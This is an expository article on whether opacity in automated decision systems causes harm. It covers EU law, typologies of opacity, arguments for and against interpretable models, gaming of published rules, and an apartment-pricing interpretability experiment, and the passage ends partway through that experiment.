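# Opacity and harm in automated decision systems

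## What opacity means and how its link to harm can be tested

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, decisions about people or machines. Governments use these systems to calculate benefits and flag suspected fraud, hospitals use them to identify patients at risk, courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, and lenders use them to approve loans. They also fly aircraft and drive cars. Some use a formula short enough to work through by hand, while others use models with millions or billions of learned numbers, and even the designers of these models cannot follow how a given input produces a given output.

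Many people assume that a system nobody can understand is more dangerous than one whose rules anybody can read. They reason that nobody can tell a decision is wrong without seeing how it was made. Whether they are right is an empirical question, but it is hard to test, partly because "opacity" has several meanings and harm is difficult to count.

### Where the claim comes from

Two books did much to spread the idea that opacity is linked to harm. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale described how firms in finance, internet search and consumer scoring hide their methods from the people they judge. A year later, in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil identified the worst models by three features: opacity, scale and the damage they do. Her scheme is useful for warning people about such models, but it can't test whether opacity causes the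 damage, because damage is part of the definition. A test would also need to include opaque systems that harmed nobody and transparent ones that harmed many.

European legislators addressed this concern in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them rests solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case from Vienna. According to the Vienna court, a credit agency had given a woman information that showed her credit standing to be very good, while its actual profiling rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month for a mobile phone contract. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", and that a company does not satisfy it by handing over a complex formula. Lawyers Week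 reported that national law also may not impose a blanket ban on such requests to protect trade secrets. The court saw the right's main purpose as contestability, which is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it corrected.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds design duties for "high-risk" systems, including tools for hiring, education, policing, migration, essential services and the courts. Under *Article 13*, providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. *Recital 72* gives the "opacity and complexity" of certain systems as the reason for this duty. *Article 86* lets people who believe they were harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output demand an explanation of the system's role in it.

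The design duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses just listed and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, in an amendment that has been in force since 27 July 2026. The original dates, given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Legislators attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendment's preamble still lists a lack of transparency among the risks inherent to AI systems, alongside bias and poor accuracy. Legislators therefore assume that opacity is linked to harm, but there is no record yet of whether these duties reduce harm.

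### Secrecy, skill and complexity

The standard analysis of opacity comes from *How the machine ‘thinks’* by Jenna Burrell (2016), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. She distinguished opacity that comes from deliberate corporate or state secrecy, from technical illiteracy, and from the way machine learning models work at the scale needed to be useful. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) relabelled these intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity, and remarked that the debate had often conflated them.

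Different kinds of opacity call for different remedies, as the law professor Ignacio Cofone points out. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* argues that if a model is too complex to explain fully, its engineers can still disclose what data went in, how they tested it and how often it errs. If the affected person lacks training, an expert can interpret the system for them. If the owner is withholding information, somebody has to ask whether the reason for doing so is valid.

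Lack of skill depends on the reader. A statistician can easily understand a regression formula that is useless to a benefit claimant. The other two depend on the model and on its owner's conduct, and the claim about harm depends on distinguishing them. A model has *technical opacity* when it is too complex for even an expert with full access to follow how inputs become outputs. *Secrecy* means that the owner withholds the model's workings from those affected, from users or from the public, whether or not anyone could understand them. A model can therefore have technical opacity, secrecy, both or neither.

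| | Workings open to inspection | Workings withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **An expert can follow the model** | Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child-welfare risk score from a logistic regression | A conventional credit scorecard, which adds up points, when the lender keeps the points to itself |
| **No expert can follow the model** | A large language model with open weights, which anyone can download | Amazon's abandoned CV screener |

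The Amazon case shows how easily the columns and rows overlap. The company trained a model on ten years of CVs, and the model learned to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or sports. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, present this as technical opacity because the bias was not in any single rule that an auditor could read. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, open with the same case to introduce deliberate opacity. Both descriptions fit, but Amazon discovered the bias by testing the model's outputs, so the model's complexity did not prevent someone with access from detecting it.

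People often call a simple formula a "black box" if it is kept secret. To a rejected applicant, it looks the same as a neural network, since both give a score without reasons. Scholars have encouraged this usage. Busuioc et al. (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, trace the opacity of AI to both technical complexity and proprietary ownership. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, counts both proprietary and incomprehensible functions as black boxes. Cofone and Strandburg quote Andrew Selbst and colleagues' wry summary of the black box as villain: "The black box is a trade secret. It's inscrutable. It's both."

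A court can order a company to disclose a secret formula, but it can't make a neural network easy to follow by order. Critics who blame complexity for harm caused by secrecy will overlook the obvious remedy, disclosure, and a study that pools the two will attribute harm from secrecy to technical opacity. From here on, "black-box model" therefore means only a learned model with technical opacity, such as a large tree ensemble or a neural network.

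### Five types of system

Rystrøm and colleagues offer a finer classification, which helps in interpreting the evidence. They put two systems in different categories only when a technical difference between them changes what a citizen, official or auditor can do.

*Hand-coded* systems run on rules that programmers wrote. Examples include the benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California, whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules. Even a rule that every official can read may cause harm. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which may discriminate against women on maternity leave. When thousands of rules interact, the system can also become too complex for anyone to keep in mind.

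*Glass-box* systems learn their rules from data, but experts can inspect the result. Allegheny County's tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and an auditor can look up which variables push a score higher. Inspection becomes harder when a system has thousands of variables, so there is no sharp boundary between this type and the next.

In this typology, *black-box* systems are complex models trained for one task. Auditors have to probe them from outside by varying the inputs and watching the outputs.

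*General-purpose* systems, such as large language models, receive broad training, usually from an outside supplier, and the deploying organisation then adapts them. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute this error to a lack of testing for the local task, which is a different fault from opacity.

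*Agentic* systems pursue goals over many steps and act on their surroundings. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to make it more agentic. The typology also includes autonomous vehicles in this category, but they fit slightly awkwardly because it describes agentic systems as a subset of general-purpose ones.

A legible rule, which a person with access can read and work through by hand, usually belongs to a hand-coded or small glass-box system. Black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems all have technical opacity. Neither group is necessarily better. *Opaque decision-making in organizations* (2023) starts from the observation that many decision rules are rational but opaque and many others are irrational but transparent.

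Researchers often lose track of which type of system they are studying. Rystrøm and colleagues read 91 highly cited papers on AI in public administration and digital government, published from 2019 to 2025. They found that 55% gave too little detail to identify the type of system studied, and 31% had at least one consequential mismatch between the system that motivated the paper and the system it examined. For example, a paper might open with the dangers of black-box risk scoring and then analyse a rule-based eligibility calculator. They also found that 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than the system studied could support. Where the type was clear, black-box systems were the most common subject, with 19 papers, and no paper studied an agentic system.

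The rates for these 91 papers are probably underestimates, because a second coder could remove flags but not add them, and removed 20 of 148. We don't know whether other fields do better. Selecting papers by citations favours conceptual papers over applied case studies, and research on medicine or credit may be more exact. Still, a reader who finds "opaque AI" blamed for an injustice should check what the software was.

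### What counts as harm

Harm here covers wrongful loss (of money, liberty, care or a job), physical injury, and errors that fall more heavily on one group than on another. Much of the literature measures only the last of these. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that this focus is too narrow. One of his examples is the debate over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, where equal error rates would not settle whether it is just to detain people for crimes they have yet to commit. He also describes a video interview tool that scored the same candidate much higher after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool might deny people jobs arbitrarily, even if it treated every group alike.

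Narayanan also counts indignity and stalled reform among the harms. These harms are real, but nobody has a common unit for measuring them, so comparisons between systems mostly have to leave them out.

Even with a narrow definition, "does opacity cause harm?" bundles together three questions: whether opacity makes harm more likely, whether it makes harm larger, and whether it makes harm last longer. A rough formula keeps them apart. Suppose a system makes *N* decisions a month, a fraction *p* of them are wrongful, each wrongful decision costs the person *s* on average, and the fault runs for *T* months before someone corrects it. Then

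*total harm = N × p × s × T*

Opacity might raise *p* if designers overlook a bad variable that they would have spotted in a readable formula. It might raise *s* if officials attach harsher consequences to a score they cannot judge, and *T* if victims and auditors cannot locate the fault. It could also raise some of these quantities while lowering others. At 10,000 decisions a month, a legible rule that is wrong 2% of the time produces 4,800 wrongful decisions in 24 months. A complex model that is wrong 1% of the time produces the same number if its fault goes uncorrected for 48 months.

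The case of nH Predict shows how hard these quantities are to observe. A subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth used this tool to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital, and managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction. According to a lawsuit that Cofone cites, about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to fewer than 200 appeals and at most about 180 reversals. Neither the reversal rate nor the number of reversals shows how many of the 100,000 denials were wrong. The rate may be higher among appealed denials because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and the number leaves out any wrongful denials that patients didn't appeal.

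Cofone concludes that secrecy kept the problem going, because the company held the appeal and reversal figures all along and reading them required no insight into the model. That seems right about *T*. But Cofone does not state what type of model nH Predict is, so we cannot tell from this case whether a more legible model would have made fewer errors.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares an opaque and a legible system on the same task. Organisations tend to use neural networks for images and other unstructured data, where simple formulas do poorly, and hand-coded rules for benefit entitlements. A raw comparison of the harm from each would therefore partly measure differences between the tasks. The test also has to hold secrecy constant, to separate the effects of a model being hard to understand from the effects of its owner withholding information.

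The test also requires knowing the exposure, which is the number of decisions, patients or miles over which harm could have occurred. Ten scandals involving legible rules and two involving neural networks would not show which is more dangerous without a count of the decisions each made. The stakes must also be comparable, because a wrongful debt notice does more harm than a wrong film recommendation, though both are errors.

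Finally, a test must compare the automated system with a stated alternative, usually a human decision. People are not transparent either, and they may do worse. Narayanan observes that traditional job interviews are not very effective, and that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in scattered human judgements. Automated systems may therefore have a bad reputation partly because their mistakes are easier to count.

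No single kind of evidence meets all these conditions. Laboratory experiments come closest to isolating the effect of opacity, because researchers can show one group how a model works and hide this from another while keeping everything else the same. However, the participants often have little at stake. Economists can make a similar comparison using real loan records, by running a simple scorecard and a complex model on the same borrowers. Audits of deployed scores, such as COMPAS or the sepsis warning that the hospital software firm Epic sells, measure error rates on real cases, but usually for only one score at a time.

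Randomised trials can compare a system with ordinary practice, but they measure the effect of the whole deployment, and opacity is only one part of that. Public inquiries are best at explaining why a failing system was allowed to keep running, because they can obtain internal documents and question officials. But governments open them after disasters, so they do not cover systems that worked. In aviation and driving, flight hours and miles driven measure how much a system was used, and investigators reconstruct individual failures in unusual detail. Incident databases cover the widest range of harms but are the weakest basis for comparison, because they do not record how often each system ran without incident.

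## Theoretical arguments for and against the link

Theorists disagree about whether opacity raises harm, partly because they have different kinds of opacity in mind. Critics of opaque systems fear that errors go unnoticed in complex models, or that owners use secrecy to hide bad systems. Their opponents point out that simple rules leave out information, that people can exploit rules they can read, and that doctors already rely on treatments nobody fully understands.

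### The case against black-box models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people can't fix faults they can't see. One of her examples is a neural network for reading X-rays. Its developers noticed that it was using the word "portable", which was printed on some images and described the X-ray machine, not the patient. The example shows that a network can pick up a meaningless cue without anyone intending it, and Rudin thinks a readable model would have exposed the cue at once. It doesn't prove that complexity hides such faults permanently, since the developers did find this one.

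People who use a score also need to know what it leaves out. COMPAS, the reoffending score used in US courts, does not factor in the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already accounts for it may give a serious offence too little weight.

Developers often respond to opacity by adding a post-hoc explanation, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin thinks this makes the problem worse. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misrepresents the original in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

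A model built to imitate another can match its outputs and still give a false picture of how they were produced. Suppose a model predicts arrest from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an imitation that uses race could match the predictions well, and a defendant might then hear that the model predicted his arrest because he is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Such an explanation would be wrong about the cause of any gap in outcomes between black and white defendants, even though the gap would be real.

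COMPAS is a poor example for an argument against complexity. Rudin says its documentation suggests a formula that people could interpret if the owner published it, so its opacity comes from secrecy. She also objects that the score needs more than 130 inputs, which leaves room for typing errors. If each input independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A public formula with as many inputs would have the same problem, although a defendant who could see the form might spot the error.

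Rudin's argument also depends on black-box models not being much more accurate than interpretable ones. If they were, people might reasonably accept some hidden faults in exchange for fewer errors overall. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data, which means tables of meaningful variables such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

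She also describes how to search for a readable model. The computer looks for the set of rules that minimises

*share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules*

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a new rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. These searches can be very slow, but on data from Broward County, Florida, one program found the best list in under a minute. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS.

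Rudin therefore proposes banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of black-box models to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, tested simple rules on 165,000 bail decisions for non-violent offences in a large US jurisdiction. Their score adds points for a defendant's age and for past failures to appear in court. A 22-year-old who has missed one court date gets 6 + 6 = 12 points, while a 35-year-old with the same record gets 2 + 6 = 8. The rule releases anyone below 10.5, so it would set bail for the younger defendant and release the older one.

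This two-variable rule performed almost identically to a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that used 64 variables. The researchers estimated that the rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with the 69% judges released, while the share who missed court would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. These are estimates because court records don't show what a defendant would have done under a different decision. When the researchers allowed for facts that judges might have seen but the records lacked, the estimates typically moved by half a percentage point, or by about one point under more extreme assumptions.

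Jung and colleagues then compared the two approaches on 22 public datasets, covering tasks such as approving credit and classifying tumours. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Rules with at most five variables and small whole-number weights averaged 87%, against 92% for random forests. The researchers describe this gap as smaller than one might have thought, but the simple rules ranked 13 in every 100 pairs wrongly, compared with 8 for the forests. The choice of datasets probably favoured the simple rules, because the researchers left out image recognition and other tasks that a person couldn't plausibly learn from the given variables.

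They also offer a mathematical reason why simple rules do so well. A yes-or-no decision depends only on which side of a threshold a score falls, so small errors in the score often change nothing. If simplifying a model adds random noise to its scores, and the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, then

*AUC after simplifying = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC before) / √(1 + γ))*

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the scores within each class. An AUC of 92% falls to about 87% when γ is 0.5 and to about 84% when γ is 1.

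A newer study uses transplant organs to measure the downside of readability. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient, largely because they deteriorate while officials offer them in strict waiting-list order. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether anyone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Officials could then offer the hard-to-place kidneys out of order, before they deteriorated too far.

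Their readable system, the Arbitrator, combines a single decision tree with 80 rules drawn from a random forest. It acts on a rule only when the evidence is strong enough that statistical uncertainty would not change the recommended action. Its rules settled 93.5% of cases in a test set of 21,574 kidneys, and the researchers left the rest to XGBoost, a black-box model that combines many decision trees. The combined system was right in 80.2% of cases, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone. The combined system's average penalty per decision, which counts a missed hard-to-place kidney as twice as bad as an unnecessary departure from the waiting list, was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's.

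About two-thirds of this loss came from difficult cases, the 14.2% of kidneys for which only the tree or only the forest rules reached a decision. When both supported the same action, as they did for 79.4% of kidneys, the readable system was nearly as accurate as XGBoost (84.9% against 85.3%). Of 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had gone to waste, the readable system flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079, so choosing the readable system would have meant 159 fewer chances to save a usable organ.

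Because the rules were readable, Pollack and colleagues could also question their measure of accuracy, which was how well the rules matched transplant centres' past decisions. Those decisions may have been wrong. The researchers had an AI agent compare 113 of the learned rules with medical literature. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of the eight involved kidneys with acute injury, which centres had tended to refuse, although recent studies suggest that this injury need not shorten the life of the transplant. The agent chose both the literature and the criteria, and the researchers want clinicians to review its suggestions. Even so, reviewers could check 113 rules far more easily than 21,574 separate predictions.

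Rudin is right that complexity doesn't always improve accuracy, and the bail rule is a good example. But using a simpler model sometimes reduces accuracy, even with structured data. A hospital choosing between these kidney systems would have to weigh the readable system's measured loss of accuracy against the chance to find faults that it might miss in the other.

### Secrecy as cover for bad systems

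Cofone and Strandburg worry more about what the owners of automated decision systems want than about what experts can understand. They borrow the principal-agent problem from economics, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal who can't fully observe the agent's work. Here the public is the principal, and the agents are the agencies and firms that design, buy or run these systems. Cofone and Strandburg count private lenders and employers as agents because, they argue, discrimination and consumer law give these firms duties to the public.

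The owner of a decision system may choose a cheap design whose errors harm other people. The owner then has a reason to resist disclosure, which might reveal the poor design. Trade secrecy and the risk that people will manipulate the system provide respectable grounds for refusing. Cofone and Strandburg don't dismiss these grounds, but they think owners will exaggerate them. Owners may also choose a complex model so that nobody can expect them to explain it.

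To catch such cases, they propose examining a system's *error profile*, which is how often it wrongly refuses people and how often it wrongly favours them in each group. An owner can publish these figures without revealing the formula. If both kinds of error are rare in every group, there is little reason to suspect bad design, and how much else to disclose can depend on concerns about innovation or manipulation. If both are common, the public should be suspicious, and there is probably little innovation worth protecting.

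Most systems fall in between, and for these Cofone and Strandburg look for lopsided errors. Wrongly denying food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly does more harm than wrongly granting them, so a moderately accurate system should err towards granting. If it mostly errs towards refusing, its owner should have to explain why. Gaps in error rates between groups should also raise questions. A system with an overall error rate of 10% could have a rate of 3% in one group and 35% in another, if the first group made up about 78% of the people judged. Strong patterns of either kind would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the owner could rebut with a good justification.

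The test can be no more reliable than the records it uses. A court never learns whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released. Many systems also predict a *proxy target*, a measurable quantity used in place of what their users care about, such as arrests instead of crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a system that predicts arrests equally well for everyone could pass the test while repeating the bias.

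The error profile uses only decisions and outcomes, so it works as well for a neural network as for a formula. On this account, the main danger is therefore secrecy combined with bad incentives, and technical opacity matters mainly as an excuse.

### How simple scores can hurt disadvantaged groups

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves two theorems that count against the common expectation that readable models are fairer because auditors can check them for bias. The paper defines a simple score as one that sorts applicants into cells by some of their features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in a cell that cell's average value. Short decision trees work like this, as do scores that drop most of the available variables.

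Suppose a college ignores admissions essays to keep its score simple. Among applicants with good grades, 40 come from an advantaged group, A, and 40 from a disadvantaged group, D. In group A, 30 wrote strong essays and 10 wrote weak ones. In group D, whose members attended poorer schools, the numbers are reversed. An applicant with a strong essay is worth 1.0 to the college and one with a weak essay 0.6, whichever group they belong to. Across both groups, 40 essays are strong and 40 are weak, so the simple score gives all these applicants the average, 0.8.

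The first theorem is that some more complex ranking always does better than a simple score on both quality and equity, where equity means D's share of places. In the example, if the college has 40 places and draws lots among all 80 applicants, average quality is 0.80 and, on average, 20 of those admitted are from D. If it instead ranks the ten strong D applicants first and draws lots among the other 70 for the remaining 30 places, average quality rises to about 0.83 and the expected number from D to about 23. Both measures improve for any intake below 80.

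The second theorem concerns the incentive to discriminate that the college creates by simplifying its score. If the college read the essays, it would learn nothing more about an applicant's quality from their group. If it ignores the essays, group membership becomes informative, because applicants from group A average 0.9 and those from group D average 0.7. A college that cared only about quality could then fill all 40 places from group A, raising average quality from 0.8 to 0.9 and admitting nobody from group D.

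Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. A large field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. Employers who could no longer see the record may have relied more on race.

These theorems prove that a better ranking exists, but a black-box model trained to replace a simple score may not produce it, and may not help group D. If the college trained a model to predict worth as accurately as possible from grades and essays, the model would rank the 40 applicants with strong essays first, and the 40 places would go to 30 applicants from A and 10 from D. Average quality would rise to 1.0, but D's share of places would fall from half to a quarter. The ranking that improved both measures deliberately used group membership, which the law may forbid when the groups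 are defined by race or sex.

The theorems also concern missing information rather than opacity. A neural network that is not given the essays has the same problem as a short formula that leaves them out, while a long but readable table that includes them does not. Designers should therefore be careful about dropping variables that let disadvantaged people show their strengths.

### Gaming a published rule, and guessing at a secret one

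System owners often defend secrecy by saying people would *game* a published rule, which means raising their scores without improving what the scores are supposed to measure. In *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, gives three conditions that make this a serious risk. The people judged must have strong incentives to raise their scores, they must be able to work out how inputs affect decisions, and what the system measures must differ from what its owner wants. He thinks credit scores and search rankings meet all three, since whole industries exist to improve them. Lenders can also game credit scores when they know which cutoff matters to the buyers of their loans.

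Where the conditions hold, Talbert would open systems to regulators and auditors but not publish their detailed criteria. He admits this makes it harder for individuals to challenge decisions. Rudin replies that a rule people can game was probably badly designed, because raising one's credit score, for example, should require becoming more creditworthy. That is a sound goal, but few measures match their users' aims so closely.

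*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) compares the designer's cost when users know the algorithm and respond to it strategically with the designer's cost when the algorithm is hidden. It defines the price of transparency as the ratio of the first to the second, so a value above 1 means that disclosure leaves the designer worse off.

Later work shows that secrecy, too, can increase errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that when a rule is secret, applicants still try to influence its decisions by guessing at it, often from friends' experiences. In Germany, for example, volunteers collected people's data to reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit score. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as the owner's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, minus the rate when they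 respond to the real rule.

A small mistake in the guess can do a lot of damage. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone whose true score is at least 600, and it knows that applicants can easily inflate their scores by up to 50 points, so it sets the bar at 650. If it publishes the bar, everyone with a true score of at least 600 can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank gets exactly the borrowers it wants.

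Now suppose the bank keeps the bar secret and applicants guess that it is 640. Those with scores between 600 and 639 inflate them only to 640, and those between 640 and 649 do nothing because they think they qualify. The bank refuses all of them, although every one is creditworthy. A 10-point error in the guess thus leads to wrongful refusals across a 50-point band.

In experiments, some using a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that the price of opacity can be large. Secrecy could also disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections, who have less information for guessing the rule. But the price of opacity can be negative when applicants' mistakes cancel out errors in the rule. The result also assumes that the bank designed its rule for well-informed applicants and then hid it, and a bank that could predict applicants' guesses would do better.

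Disclosure may even make a system more accurate. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, model an employer that uses a causal feature, such as education that makes people more productive, and a second feature that merely tends to accompany talent and is easy to fake. If the employer publishes its rule, everyone fakes the second feature and it stops being useful. Talented applicants then have to invest more in the causal feature to stand out, which can leave the employer with better staff than before. The extra investment often leaves applicants worse off, though, and in most cases where the employer prefers disclosure, applicants prefer secrecy.

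A similar result holds for decision-makers who choose among rules at random. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) proves that revealing the random choice to applicants can make the average excess error shrink towards zero over time. If the choice stays hidden, total excess error can keep growing in proportion to the number of decisions, because the decision-maker has less control over how applicants respond.

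In theory, therefore, publishing a rule can help or hurt, depending on how easily people can fake the inputs, how well they can guess a hidden rule, and whether their efforts to score better also make them better candidates. These theoretical models all concern secrecy, and they give an owner no reason to use a system that its own experts can't understand.

### Reliability without understanding

Philosophers who think results matter more than mechanisms challenge Rudin most directly. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote Alex John London's warning that, without assurance of offsetting benefits, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. If a black-box model finds more cancers than an interpretable one, a patient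 has good reason to prefer it.

One argument against the link relies on *track-record validation*, which means judging a system by its measured results on many similar cases, without understanding its mechanism. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites Duede for the view that opacity has no bearing on reliability established this way, because the evidence consists entirely of test results. But the tests must include enough cases, and those cases must resemble the ones the system will handle in use. A model that relies on the word "portable" on X-ray images may pass every test at one hospital and fail at another that uses different equipment. Understanding the model is one way to catch this problem, though testing it at the second hospital would also catch it.

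Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate model doesn't guarantee healthier patients, because doctors have to act on its output. Doctors may reject good advice from a system they find opaque, or they may show overreliance, following a system's output when it is wrong and they could have known better. A less accurate model that doctors use well could therefore do more good than a more accurate one they misuse. This is a plausible claim about behaviour, but only experiments can show whether readable models help people use advice well.

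Another reply focuses on the person affected by a decision. A system that is right 99% of the time still makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, and we can't tell from its track record whom they affected. Huang and Grote therefore distinguish between justifying the use of a model and contesting one of its decisions. Experts can justify a model with statistics about the whole population, but someone who wants to overturn a refusal needs information about their own case.

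An automated decision can be explained without a readable model. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if your income were $5,000 higher", and software can generate one without anyone understanding the model. But a decision can have several such explanations, and the one given may not reveal discrimination. A rejected job applicant might learn that another internship would have helped, when being a white man would also have changed the result. Changing race alone or sex alone might make no difference, so a full check has to cover combinations. Three yes-or-no characteristics require seven tests, and ten require 1,023. An employer could also disclose only the explanations that suit it.

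Huang and Grote suggest letting people run a limited number of their own "what if" queries on the model. That would help with some forms of discrimination, but counterfactuals are poorly suited to finding errors in the underlying data. How easily people can contest a decision therefore depends heavily on what access they get, and a secret formula could be harder to challenge than a neural network that anyone may query.

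A comparison with human decision-makers also weakens the case against opacity. Hatherley and colleagues report an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Human decisions can be hard to account for, as in the bail data. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants without bail and others only 50%, although they saw similar cases. Young defendants who had missed court four or more times were released about as often as older defendants who had missed it once and were much less risky.

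Human institutions can also be hard to understand. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how a US agency took three years to change one number in an air quality standard, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. Caputo doesn't conclude that opacity is harmless, since courts and the public can't properly review what they can't understand. But replacing an automated system with officials won't necessarily make decisions easier to understand. Human decision-makers do have one advantage, because a judge's odd habits affect only that judge's cases, while a fault in a widely used model recurs wherever people use it.

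### What each argument predicts

These arguments lead to different expectations about what researchers should find in real systems.

| Source | Claim | What we should observe if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Complexity hides errors | On the same task, faults last longer in black-box models than in readable ones, even when investigators have full access to both |
| Cofone and Strandburg | Owners use secrecy to hide bad design | Secret systems make more errors, or more lopsided ones, than disclosed systems, whether the model is simple or complex |
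| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | Simple scores discard information that matters to disadvantaged people | Among people with the same simple score, group membership still predicts outcomes |
| The Regulatory Review | People game published rules | After publication, scores rise but outcomes don't improve |
| Ghalme and colleagues | People guess wrongly about secret rules | Publication reduces wrongful refusals of qualified applicants |
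| London and Duede | A good track record is enough | Once we know a system's accuracy in use, its opacity doesn't help predict harm |
| Huang and Grote | Accuracy doesn't help individuals challenge errors | Among equally accurate systems, people overturn more wrongful decisions where they can get information about their own case |

Some of these predictions are compatible. For example, London could be right about how often systems err, and Rudin about how long their faults last. Others conflict, because Talbert disagrees with Ghalme and colleagues about what happens after an owner publishes a rule.

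## Experiments on whether visible models help people catch errors

Rudin's case for readable models depends partly on the idea that someone who can see how a model works should be able to anticipate its output and notice when it omits a factor or gives one too much weight. They could then follow the model in ordinary cases and overrule it in unusual ones. Several experiments have tested whether people do this.

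### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants from Amazon's crowd-work site, Mechanical Turk. They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help, and all saw the same eight facts about each apartment.

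In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two of the facts or all eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature model was

*price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000*

All four versions gave the same rounded predictions for all but one test apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. Since the hidden model was also a simple formula, the experiment strictly speaking tests secrecy, not technical opacity, though participants had no reason to think the model was simple.

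After practising on ten apartments, participants moved on to twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten apartments were ordinary, with these average results:

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
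| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at anticipating its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than others followed the hidden eight-feature model. People would have made smaller errors by copying the model. Having a model improved people's estimates a lot, but seeing inside it did not improve them further.

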